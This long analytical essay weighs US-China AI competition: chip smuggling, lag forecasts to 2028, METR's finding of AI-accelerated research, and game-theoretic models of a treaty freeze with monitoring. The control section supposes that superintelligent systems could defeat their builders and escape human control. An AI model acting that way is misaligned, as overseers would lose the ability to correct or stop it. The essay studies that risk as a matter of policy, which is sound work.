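Researchers estimate how much compute China has gained by evading export controls, because nobody can observe what it would have built without them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

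If the rest of China's stock were unchanged, the smuggled chips would make up 18 to 55 percent of the total. Removing them would add one to six months to the calculated lag, depending on how many there are and how up to date Chinese training methods are. On the median estimate, stopping smuggling would add only two or three months.

Future chips matter more because the American stock is growing fast. If China's compute stopped growing while American compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the calculated lag would increase by four to seven months each year. The lag would grow from today's four to eight months to roughly 12 to 22 months by the end of 2028. Controls on compute could achieve little more than that in two years, because China would keep making its own chips.

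Controls may also help Chinese chipmakers by giving their customers fewer alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing turned away H200s to build demand for domestic chips. According to Epoch, Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in them, and Huawei could use what they learn to improve its software and its next designs. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls and still depends on foreign technology. The H200 episode suggests that Beijing wants a domestic industry whether or not Washington sells to it. If so, lifting the controls would do little to change that but would give Chinese developers more compute in the meantime.

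### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its scenarios in May 2026. In the first, the United States closes the loopholes involving smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and stops most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and pulling further away, and China doesn't match the new abilities of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes stay open and the United States loosens its export controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, and China makes up for the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheaper systems abroad.

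Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. In the earlier table, a ratio of 11 gives a lag of 18 months if China uses old methods but only 11 months if it has the newest ones. So to reach Anthropic's range, the United States would have to slow the spread of its methods as well as increase its compute advantage. Chip policy has a long record to learn from, but efforts to stop distillation are new and nobody has shown that they work.

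The scenarios would look very different to a government considering a freeze. The best American models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since late 2024. At that rate, a lead of 12 to 24 months would be 14 to 28 points, compared with an average lead of 8 points in the first part of 2026. A lead of 21 points, the middle of that range, is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

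ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of unfounded confidence and of ignoring contrary evidence. That seems unfair to Anthropic's claims about chips, which independent estimates mostly support. The criticism is fairer when applied to Anthropic's claim that 2026 may be a "breakaway opportunity", because American companies had a large advantage in compute the whole time Chinese models were catching up. Anthropic's paper also presents no scenario in which controls tighten and Chinese developers still stay close.

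### Three forecasts for the end of 2028

The ranges below start from the calculated lags and take into account that Chinese models have so far done somewhat better than expected from compute alone.

| Forecast | US compute as a multiple of China's | Lag at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The lead widens | 15 to 25 | 10 to 20 months |
| The lead stays about the same | 5 to 10 | 4 to 9 months |
| The lead shrinks | 3 to 5 | 1 to 4 months |

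The lead would widen if China had to rely mostly on its own chips and found American models harder to copy. It would stay about the same if Chinese companies kept finding foreign compute as fast as Washington closed off old sources. It would probably shrink only if China got a large new supply of chips, or if a shortage of money or electricity slowed American expansion.

Past experience best supports a forecast that the lead will stay roughly constant. Washington has tightened its export controls several times since 2022, yet China's measured lag has shrunk. But those controls still allowed remote access to chips, and Chinese firms relied partly on stockpiled parts. Both conditions are now changing, so a wider lead is more likely than that record suggests.

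Some evidence will arrive soon, because the 90-day period for licences ends in mid-February 2027. If the rule works, Nvidia's sales to Southeast Asia should fall, and Chinese companies should complain more about shortages or raise their prices. If sales to Malaysia stay steady and Chinese customs keep recording servers that Malaysian customs do not, the chips are probably still reaching China.

Huawei's production in 2027 will be a good test of the forecasts about memory. Output well below this year's 1.5 million chips would suggest that the stockpile was as important as Epoch thinks. Continued growth without smuggled memory would point to a shrinking lead, especially if CXMT is devoting more than the expected 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of the year. A leading Chinese model trained entirely on domestic chips would be even stronger evidence if it also did well on private tests.

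The measured lag will respond slowly, because Chinese developers will train the models they release in early 2027 on chips they already own or rent. A strong release in those months would be little evidence of whether the November rule is working. If the lag on private tests is above nine months by early 2028, the controls are probably working. If it is still about six months, Chinese developers have probably found other sources of compute or learned to do without it.

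## Judging whether the first country to transformative AI gains a decisive advantage

If the forecasts above are right, the United States will be between one and 20 months ahead of China at the end of 2028. In most industries, a company that is a year ahead sells more until its rivals catch up. Many people who want the United States to race expect much more from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economic and military power on the scale of an industrial revolution or faster. They think the first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on every rival and stay ahead.

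### The case for a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of a decisive advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), defining it as advantages great enough to allow "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). He thought the first project was more likely to gain it if AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks than if it took years, because rivals would have no time to catch up.

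Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as a comparison. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, destroying more than 3,000 tanks and losing 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

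The argument needs four things to be true:

- AI speeds up AI research, so a lead of months becomes a large gap in ability.
- The leader turns that ability into military or economic power before its rivals can respond.
- The leader can then stop them from catching up.
- The leader keeps control of its own AI systems.

If each of these four steps had a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 24 percent chance. Someone can therefore find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

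### How faster research widens a gap

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and both are progressing at the same rate. The United States then builds systems that can do AI research, and its progress speeds up tenfold. China builds similar systems six months later. By then the United States has made 60 months of progress at the old rate, so its lead in ability has grown from six months' worth to five years' worth, although China is still only six months behind on the calendar.

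The gap then depends on how long the faster pace lasts and whether China has to build its own research systems. The table gives the gap in months of progress at the ordinary pace.

| Months after the US speeds up | Both countries stay at the faster pace | The faster pace lasts three months for each country | China steals the first US research system after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
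| 3 | 33 | 33 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 33 | 20 |
| 9 | 60 | 6 | 20 |

If progress runs into a limit after three months, the gap returns to its old size once China has had its own three fast months. The United States would have less than nine months to use its larger lead.

Even the 60-month gap is smaller than the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years. At ten times the ordinary pace of progress, a country would need a lead of two to three calendar years to open a gap that large. If its lead were six months, progress would have to be 40 to 60 times faster than usual. Both figures assume that military technology advances as fast as AI does, which favors Aschenbrenner's argument.

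The two countries might also speed up by different amounts. China has perhaps a seventh of the American compute, so it could run fewer automated researchers and test fewer of their ideas. If Chinese progress sped up only fivefold, the American lead would grow by both measures. A year after the American speed-up, the gap would be 90 months of progress at the ordinary pace, and the calendar lag would have grown from six months to nine.

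### What METR found at Anthropic

A tenfold speed-up is hypothetical, but a smaller one seems to have begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of this acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

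The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress may be slower in work without them. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

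Outsiders can't check the main conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers. If so, at least some of what makes Anthropic's research faster would help a rival that obtained it.

If the pace of American progress had doubled while China's stayed the same, a six-month Chinese lag would have grown to nine months after a year, and the gap would have tripled to 18 months of progress at the old pace. Yet the measured Chinese lag did not grow during the year in which METR found the acceleration. Chinese developers may have sped up too, by using their own AI tools or by copying. The American lead may also have grown in models that were not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public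 models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The case for acceleration is much stronger when the data include Anthropic's internal models.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so a company needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because a company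 that works faster uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

The same arithmetic gives an idea of how hard a tenfold speed-up would be. Cotra's central assumption is that doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require them to improve 14.5 to 19 times as fast, which would take about 210 to 360 times the original labour, even before discoveries get harder. A company might supply that much labour by running many copies of better AI systems as researchers, but the copies would compete with experiments for compute.

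The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, a company has reached this point when it would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Before METR's report, the most bullish of the group had given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

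Tom Davidson, who studies fast AI progress at the research group Forethought, is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort that produces better AI. Progress accelerates only if each trip round the loop improves AI more than the one before. If each improvement were 20 percent larger than the last, the eleventh would be about six times as large as the first. If each were 20 percent smaller, all the later improvements combined would be only four times as large as the first.

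Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute will hold research back, since progress has already doubled without faster growth in compute. A shortage could still slow research later, and he thinks the evidence "could go either way". Even without a self-sustaining loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

These views lead to very different forecasts for the American lead. In Gan's scenario, where research keeps accelerating, a follower three months behind ends up half the capability scale behind. If research instead ran at two to three times the old pace, today's lag of four to eight months would equal only eight to 24 months of progress at the old pace. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits. If they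 are right, China would catch up soon after its own systems started improving themselves, much as in the example where the faster pace lasts three months. METR's evidence makes a larger gap more likely than it seemed a year ago, but a gap of decades would require a far greater speed-up than anyone has measured.

### Turning ability into power

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a slightly better AI would defeat a slightly worse one. They imagine AI capability divided into numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it would dominate one at level 29. If no single level is decisive, a country has to get many levels ahead of its rival to gain a decisive advantage.

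Economic power would take years to build up, even at extraordinary growth rates. Aschenbrenner thinks growth in the tens of percent a year is plausible once robots can do most physical work. Suppose the leader's economy grows by 30 percent a year once it has such robots, while the follower's grows by 4 percent until it has them too. A six-month head start would increase the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's by only 12 percent, while a three-year head start would almost double it.

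Weapons also take time to make. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who judge from earlier general-purpose technologies that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast a country can build them. Aschenbrenner argues that AI would solve robotics as well, and that robot factories could then make drones by the billion. But human workers would have to build the first of those factories, and the rival would be able to see them doing it.

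A lead of months would therefore have to work mostly through software. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down an opponent's forces before anyone had built a new weapon. American models also seem furthest ahead in hacking, judging by the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3. But Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks and would be hard to disrupt this way.

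Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a decisive advantage, because a country can deter an attack as long as a few of them survive it. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones and shoot down any missiles that were still launched. Suppose a surprise attack destroyed 95 percent of a rival's 300 warheads and missile defences stopped 80 percent of the rest. Three warheads would still get through, and the attacker could not rehearse the operation to find out whether it would do better.

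Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that people guessing at this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason not to rule out that superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures, but it is a weak basis for a policy of racing, because a government would be staking a great deal on a weapon that nobody can yet describe.

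### Keeping rivals from catching up

Arbel and Tokson argue that an AI race has no finish line, so a country that gets ahead has to stay ahead. They see only a few ways to make a military lead permanent, none of which is what politicians usually mean by winning a race. The leading country could conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it to prevent rebuilding, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted.

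Without such measures, rivals copy the leader's work. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model in September 2024. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges.

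Arbel and Tokson note that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. They attribute this to the huge factories, large investments and unwritten manufacturing skill these products require. They say AI is different because researchers can learn its methods from papers, from a competitor's product or by hiring the competitor's staff. The contrast is real but less complete than they suggest. Frontier AI depends on those same chipmaking machines, so a country that knows every American method may still lack the compute to use them.

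A leader could also stop rivals from distilling its best models by keeping them to itself, because distillation requires access to a model's answers. But the company would lose the income from selling them, and a spy could still steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three. Only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and they doubt that companies could reach it within months.

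Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a danger. He warned in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so weak that China could steal a finished automated researcher and use it to start its own rapid improvement. He disagrees with the sceptics mainly about whether companies can fix this in time. Until they do, a lead in models alone is unlikely to be decisive, though a lead in compute is much harder to steal.

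### Sabotage and threats of force

A rival that cannot copy the leader may try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project through covert sabotage or cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Each country would know this and hold back. They call this stand-off mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and think it would serve the major powers better than a race.

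Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see MAIM as a way to gain time at best. Attacks on data centres would not stop people from finding better algorithms, which would eventually let a country do the same work with smaller facilities that are harder to find. Companies would also improve their defences. If cyberattacks and sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model.

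Powell's rule for when a shift in power leads to war gives a rough idea of how far a threatened country would go. Suppose a decisive advantage would raise the leader's chance of winning a war from 60 percent to 100 percent. The follower then does better by attacking first if the attack would destroy less than about 29 percent of what is at stake. A full nuclear war would destroy far more, but sabotage with a 10 percent risk of causing one would destroy only about 10 percent on average, so the follower would go ahead.

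Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think governments would be more cautious. Policymakers tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over what looks like a harmless research project. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They also think an AI race would make war over Taiwan more likely, because of its chip factories.

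The threat of sabotage matters even if nobody carries it out. A leading country that fears it has to protect its data centres, hide its progress or reassure its rival, and each of these slows the country down or uses up part of its advantage.

### Keeping control of the winning systems

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence look worth winning also make it look dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat any rival, rivals have good reason to attack before the system is finished. Such a system could also defeat its builders. Even if they kept control, whoever commanded it might no longer have to answer to voters or courts.

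This objection is strong because it starts from what supporters of racing already believe. Very fast progress makes a large gap more likely and gives rivals less time to respond, but it also gives the leader less time to check its own systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. At ten times the pace, a generation that would have lasted a year lasts about five weeks.

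Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose that with progress at twice the old pace, each of the three earlier steps would have a 25 percent chance of happening, and the leader would then have a 90 percent chance of keeping control. The chance of a decisive advantage would be 1.4 percent. Now suppose that at 50 times the old pace, each earlier step would have a 75 percent chance, and the leader would have a 50 percent chance of keeping control. The leader would then have a 21 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage and a 21 percent chance of building overwhelmingly powerful systems and losing control of them.

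Aschenbrenner also takes this danger seriously, and it is one of his reasons for wanting a large lead. A country that is two years ahead, rather than two months, could stop for six months to make its systems safe. But stopping uses up the lead, so the lead has to be long enough to cover the safety work and still leave a decisive margin. If AI progress is ten times faster than before, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace, yet a Chinese programme moving at the same speed would close that whole gap if the United States stopped for six months.

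Aschenbrenner wants Washington to use its lead to set safety rules for the rest of the world. Rendall and colleagues think this would take a lot of luck. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, then accept American terms or lose a war without inflicting more harm than Americans could bear. The American government would also have to care about safety once it had won. They describe three kinds of danger in a race: a rival may overtake the leader, the competition may cause a war, or people may lose control of AI. Only the last is new, and an American victory over China would not prevent it.

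### How the answer affects the choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how doubts about a decisive advantage weaken the case for racing. They rank the outcomes for one country with numbers, where higher is better.

| What happens | Supporters of racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
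| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If racing alone is rated 4, each country should race whatever the other does. If it is rated 3, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. That result depends on an exact tie between racing and holding back, so if doubts about a decisive advantage lowered the 4 only to 3.5, racing would still be the better choice. Even in the last column, a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back.

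Whether the advantage is decisive also affects how much a leader should care whether its lead is growing or shrinking. Suppose a leader has a 73 percent chance of reaching transformative AI first, and a temporary freeze would preserve that chance. As in the earlier calculation, the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent with a freeze and 20 percent without one. A decisive advantage gives the first country all future influence, while a temporary one gives it, say, 60 percent and leaves 40 percent for the other country.

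| Type of advantage | Freeze now | Race, with the chance of being first falling to 56 percent | Race, with the chance rising to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Temporary | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

If the first country to reach transformative AI gains a decisive advantage, the trend in the leader's lead determines whether it should race or freeze. It should race if its chance of being first will rise to 90 percent and freeze if that chance will fall to 56 percent. A few months gained or lost could therefore matter more than almost anything else a government does, and a small error in measuring the lead could result in the wrong choice.

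With a temporary advantage, the leader should freeze in both cases to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even if racing would make it certain to be first. Leaving that risk aside, keeping the chance of being first at 73 percent rather than 56 is worth 0.17 if the advantage is decisive but only about 0.03 if it is temporary. A government that expects its rivals to catch up anyway therefore has little to gain by racing for a lead or by freezing merely to keep one.

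However, AI that is too weak to give anyone a decisive advantage may also be less dangerous. If racing carried a 6 percent risk instead of 20, the temporary case would give 0.52 for a freeze and, for racing, 0.48 with a falling chance or 0.55 with a rising one. The trend would again decide which choice was better, but the difference would be so small that the harm from delaying new medicines or economic growth could easily outweigh it.

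## Checking how long a freeze would preserve the lead

A freeze preserves the leader's position only if each country would catch the other cheating in time to respond. The comparisons of racing and freezing so far have mostly assumed this. Gan tests this assumption with a model of a mutual freeze and finds that the time available to respond gets shorter every month, even if neither country cheats and the capability gap never changes.

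### Plan A, the proposal under test

Gan intends his test to apply to any agreement like Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

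The plan assumes that each government will cheat if it can. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the plan, describes how the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in enormous buildings and the rest can be traced through sales records. A secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

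Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until they pause in the mid-2030s, while companies publish almost everything about how they train their models. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the plan happens.

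### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's model, the follower's monthly progress is

a × e^(γt) × φ + δ × G.

The first part is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a, grows at rate γ as the follower adds compute, and rises with φ, the boost that researchers get from using better AI. The second part is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the capability gap G each month. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that doubling research speed takes four times the compute, so the follower's research capacity doubles only once a year.

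If a stayed constant and φ were 1, the catch-up time would again follow Gan's simplest formula:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. The catch-up time divided by the calendar lag is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. This ratio is 1 for a follower that copies nothing and 2 if u is 3.9, so a six-month lag can mean a 12-month catch-up time.

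During a freeze G stays the same, but both countries keep adding compute. After a year the follower's potential research speed doubles, so u halves to 1.95 and the formula gives a catch-up time of about 8.2 months. Gan's full model gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. If the follower started cheating at the start of the freeze and the leader took ten months to notice, the leader would still be ahead, but if the cheating started a year into the freeze, the same delay would let the follower pull ahead.

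In Powell's account of shifting power, a rival grows visibly stronger. During a freeze, the gap between the two countries' models looks the same, and the only change is that the follower can close it faster.

Plan A would slow this process during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes the plan's figures, in which the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then doubles every one to three years from 2034. At the middle of that range, compute would grow tenfold over a five-year pause, whereas in Gan's example it grows that much in 20 months.

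### How the cost of monitoring sets a deadline

Gan next asks whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. He values survival at 1 and complete control at 4, and calculates what each outcome is worth to a country as (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (1 + 4 × share of control) − costs.

| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Share of control | Costs | Value |
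|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It cheats and its rival never responds | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It complies while its rival cheats | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both race. With monitoring, a country that is caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0 to it, instead of the 3.2 it would get by cheating undetected. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32 percent, because the average result of cheating is then 2.5, the same as complying.

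If inspectors discover a violation at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32 percent chance requires a rate of 0.383/w, so halving the response time, w, doubles the monitoring required. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × m for each country. A freeze is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5.

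| Months into the freeze | Time to respond (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out 18.9 months into the freeze, when the response time falls to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than accept the inspections this would require.

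Halving the cost of monitoring extends the last workable date to month 31.8. By then so little of the planned 36-month freeze is left that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the freeze can't start at all. The last workable date is month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

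### What the dates depend on

Gan calls these numbers illustrative and says his values for survival and control are not based on evidence, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that response time shrinks depends on far fewer assumptions, mainly that the cheating country's usable compute keeps growing.

That condition might not hold for a hidden project under Plan A. Gan's follower can run its whole research programme in secret. Under Plan A, inspectors would control all new chips, so a hidden project would be limited to a fixed stock of chips and would not get faster each year in this way. The danger would grow with the compute in inspected data centres, which a country could use if it deceived the inspectors or threw them out.

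The monitoring in the example is also weaker than most governments would want. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated would still have a 68 percent chance of going undetected. Cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the freeze would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even with enough monitoring, both countries may race if each expects the other to.

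Gan also treats being overtaken as a serious defeat in itself. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen models after a year but then has nobody left to copy. The leader, once it restarts, still reaches the top of Gan's capability scale first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, this follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The short deadlines apply if a country could use a temporary lead to do lasting damage, for instance through hacking.

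An agreement of this kind works best when governments fear a race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that they would never go back to one. In the game, a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, but in Gan's simulation of AI development it carries 80 percent. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered cheating early in the freeze would rather accept defeat than restart the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the freeze gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can then last only until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 percent risk instead, the threat is believable from the start, but a freeze is worth so much less that the governments would pay for enough monitoring for only a few days.

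### Why a closer rival leaves less time

Gan's most important result for a leader deciding when to freeze concerns a follower that comes to depend less on copying. In each row below, the follower is six months behind when the freeze begins. In every row but the last, it had also kept pace with the leader until then.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Its own research speed relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last workable date |
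|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | Never |
| 0%, with as much compute as the leader | 1.00 | 4.4 | Never |

Benchmarks would put all of these followers six months behind, but the US could freeze for a year and a half with the first follower and not at all with the last two. Governments would need to know how much of China's progress comes from its own research, and nobody has measured that.

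This makes it more urgent to freeze before a lead shrinks. A leader that waits for clear evidence that its lead is shrinking will want a freeze more, but will be less able to sustain one if its rival has been gaining through its own research. Cheaper monitoring helps most in such cases. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum response time would fall to about 3.4 months, and even the follower with equal compute could join a freeze.

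Gan also calculates how far behind the follower must be when a freeze begins, assuming the follower copies nothing and uses its compute as productively as the leader does. The required lag is 11.6 months if the two have equal compute, 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's compute and 4.9 months if it has a quarter.

The same formula gives the lag a freeze would need under each of the three forecasts for the end of 2028. If the American lead shrinks to between one and four months and the United States has three to five times China's compute, a freeze would need a lag of 4.3 to 5.7 months, so it could not start. If the lead stays at four to nine months and the United States has five to ten times China's compute, a freeze would need a lag of only 2.9 to 4.3 months, which the United States would probably have. These are minimum figures, because any copying would help China catch up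 faster. They also rely on Gan's invented payoffs. Even so, they suggest that a freeze would be hardest to keep under the forecast in which Washington would most want one.

A longer lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, but if it also means a larger share of control after a race, the follower has less to lose by cheating. Gan's main example gives each country half of all control. If the leader would get 55 percent, the follower gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 percent, the share used in the earlier calculations, it moves to month 2.9.

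When countries are exactly level, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. How long a freeze can last then depends on how large a lead is decisive. No freeze is workable if a six-month lead is enough, but a freeze can last until month 12.4 if the lead must reach 12 months. The case of level countries may fit Plan A better than Gan's main example does, because the plan deliberately lets several countries catch up before the pause.

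### Ways to gain more time

Gan estimates how much restrictions on the follower would lengthen the time it needs to catch up, measured from when the leader stops. He models limits on hardware, such as export controls, as slower growth in research capacity and a cut in research speed, and better protection of the leader's methods as less diffusion. He also calculates the risk of catastrophe if the leader halts alone for as long as it can without losing its lead.

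| Change | Catch-up time (months) | Risk if the leader halts alone for as long as it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Growth in the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 | 24% |
| The follower's own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 18% |

Halving diffusion helps most at the start of a freeze. But halving the growth of research capacity would become more useful as the freeze went on, because the follower would need two years instead of one to double its research speed. Gan does not address what these measures would cost or whether they are feasible.

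An agreement can also gain time by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and letting inspectors verify this. That would cut the simulated risk of catastrophe under a 36-month freeze from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Cutting the risk in the game by the same proportion makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, and moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

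Plan A relies on a harsher measure. The AI Futures Project recognises that compute not used for AI research accumulates during an agreement and could make development very fast afterwards. Forethought applies the group's estimate that ten times more compute makes an uncontrolled burst of AI progress five times faster. With a hundred times more compute by 2033, a burst that would have taken a year would take about two weeks, and by 2040 it could take less than a day.

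The proposed solution is to destroy the compute that both countries have built since the agreement, which the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The US would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland.

Forethought doubts that the victim of cheating would go through with this. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it expects retaliation. Under Plan A, a country that discovered cheating would have to destroy its rival's data centres knowing that it would also lose its own, and probably most of its new factories and robots. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because by 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much after the destruction. The threat would therefore do least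 to deter an American government that might be tempted to cheat. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically, but both countries would then have to trust those systems with much of their economies.

### When inspections are themselves a threat

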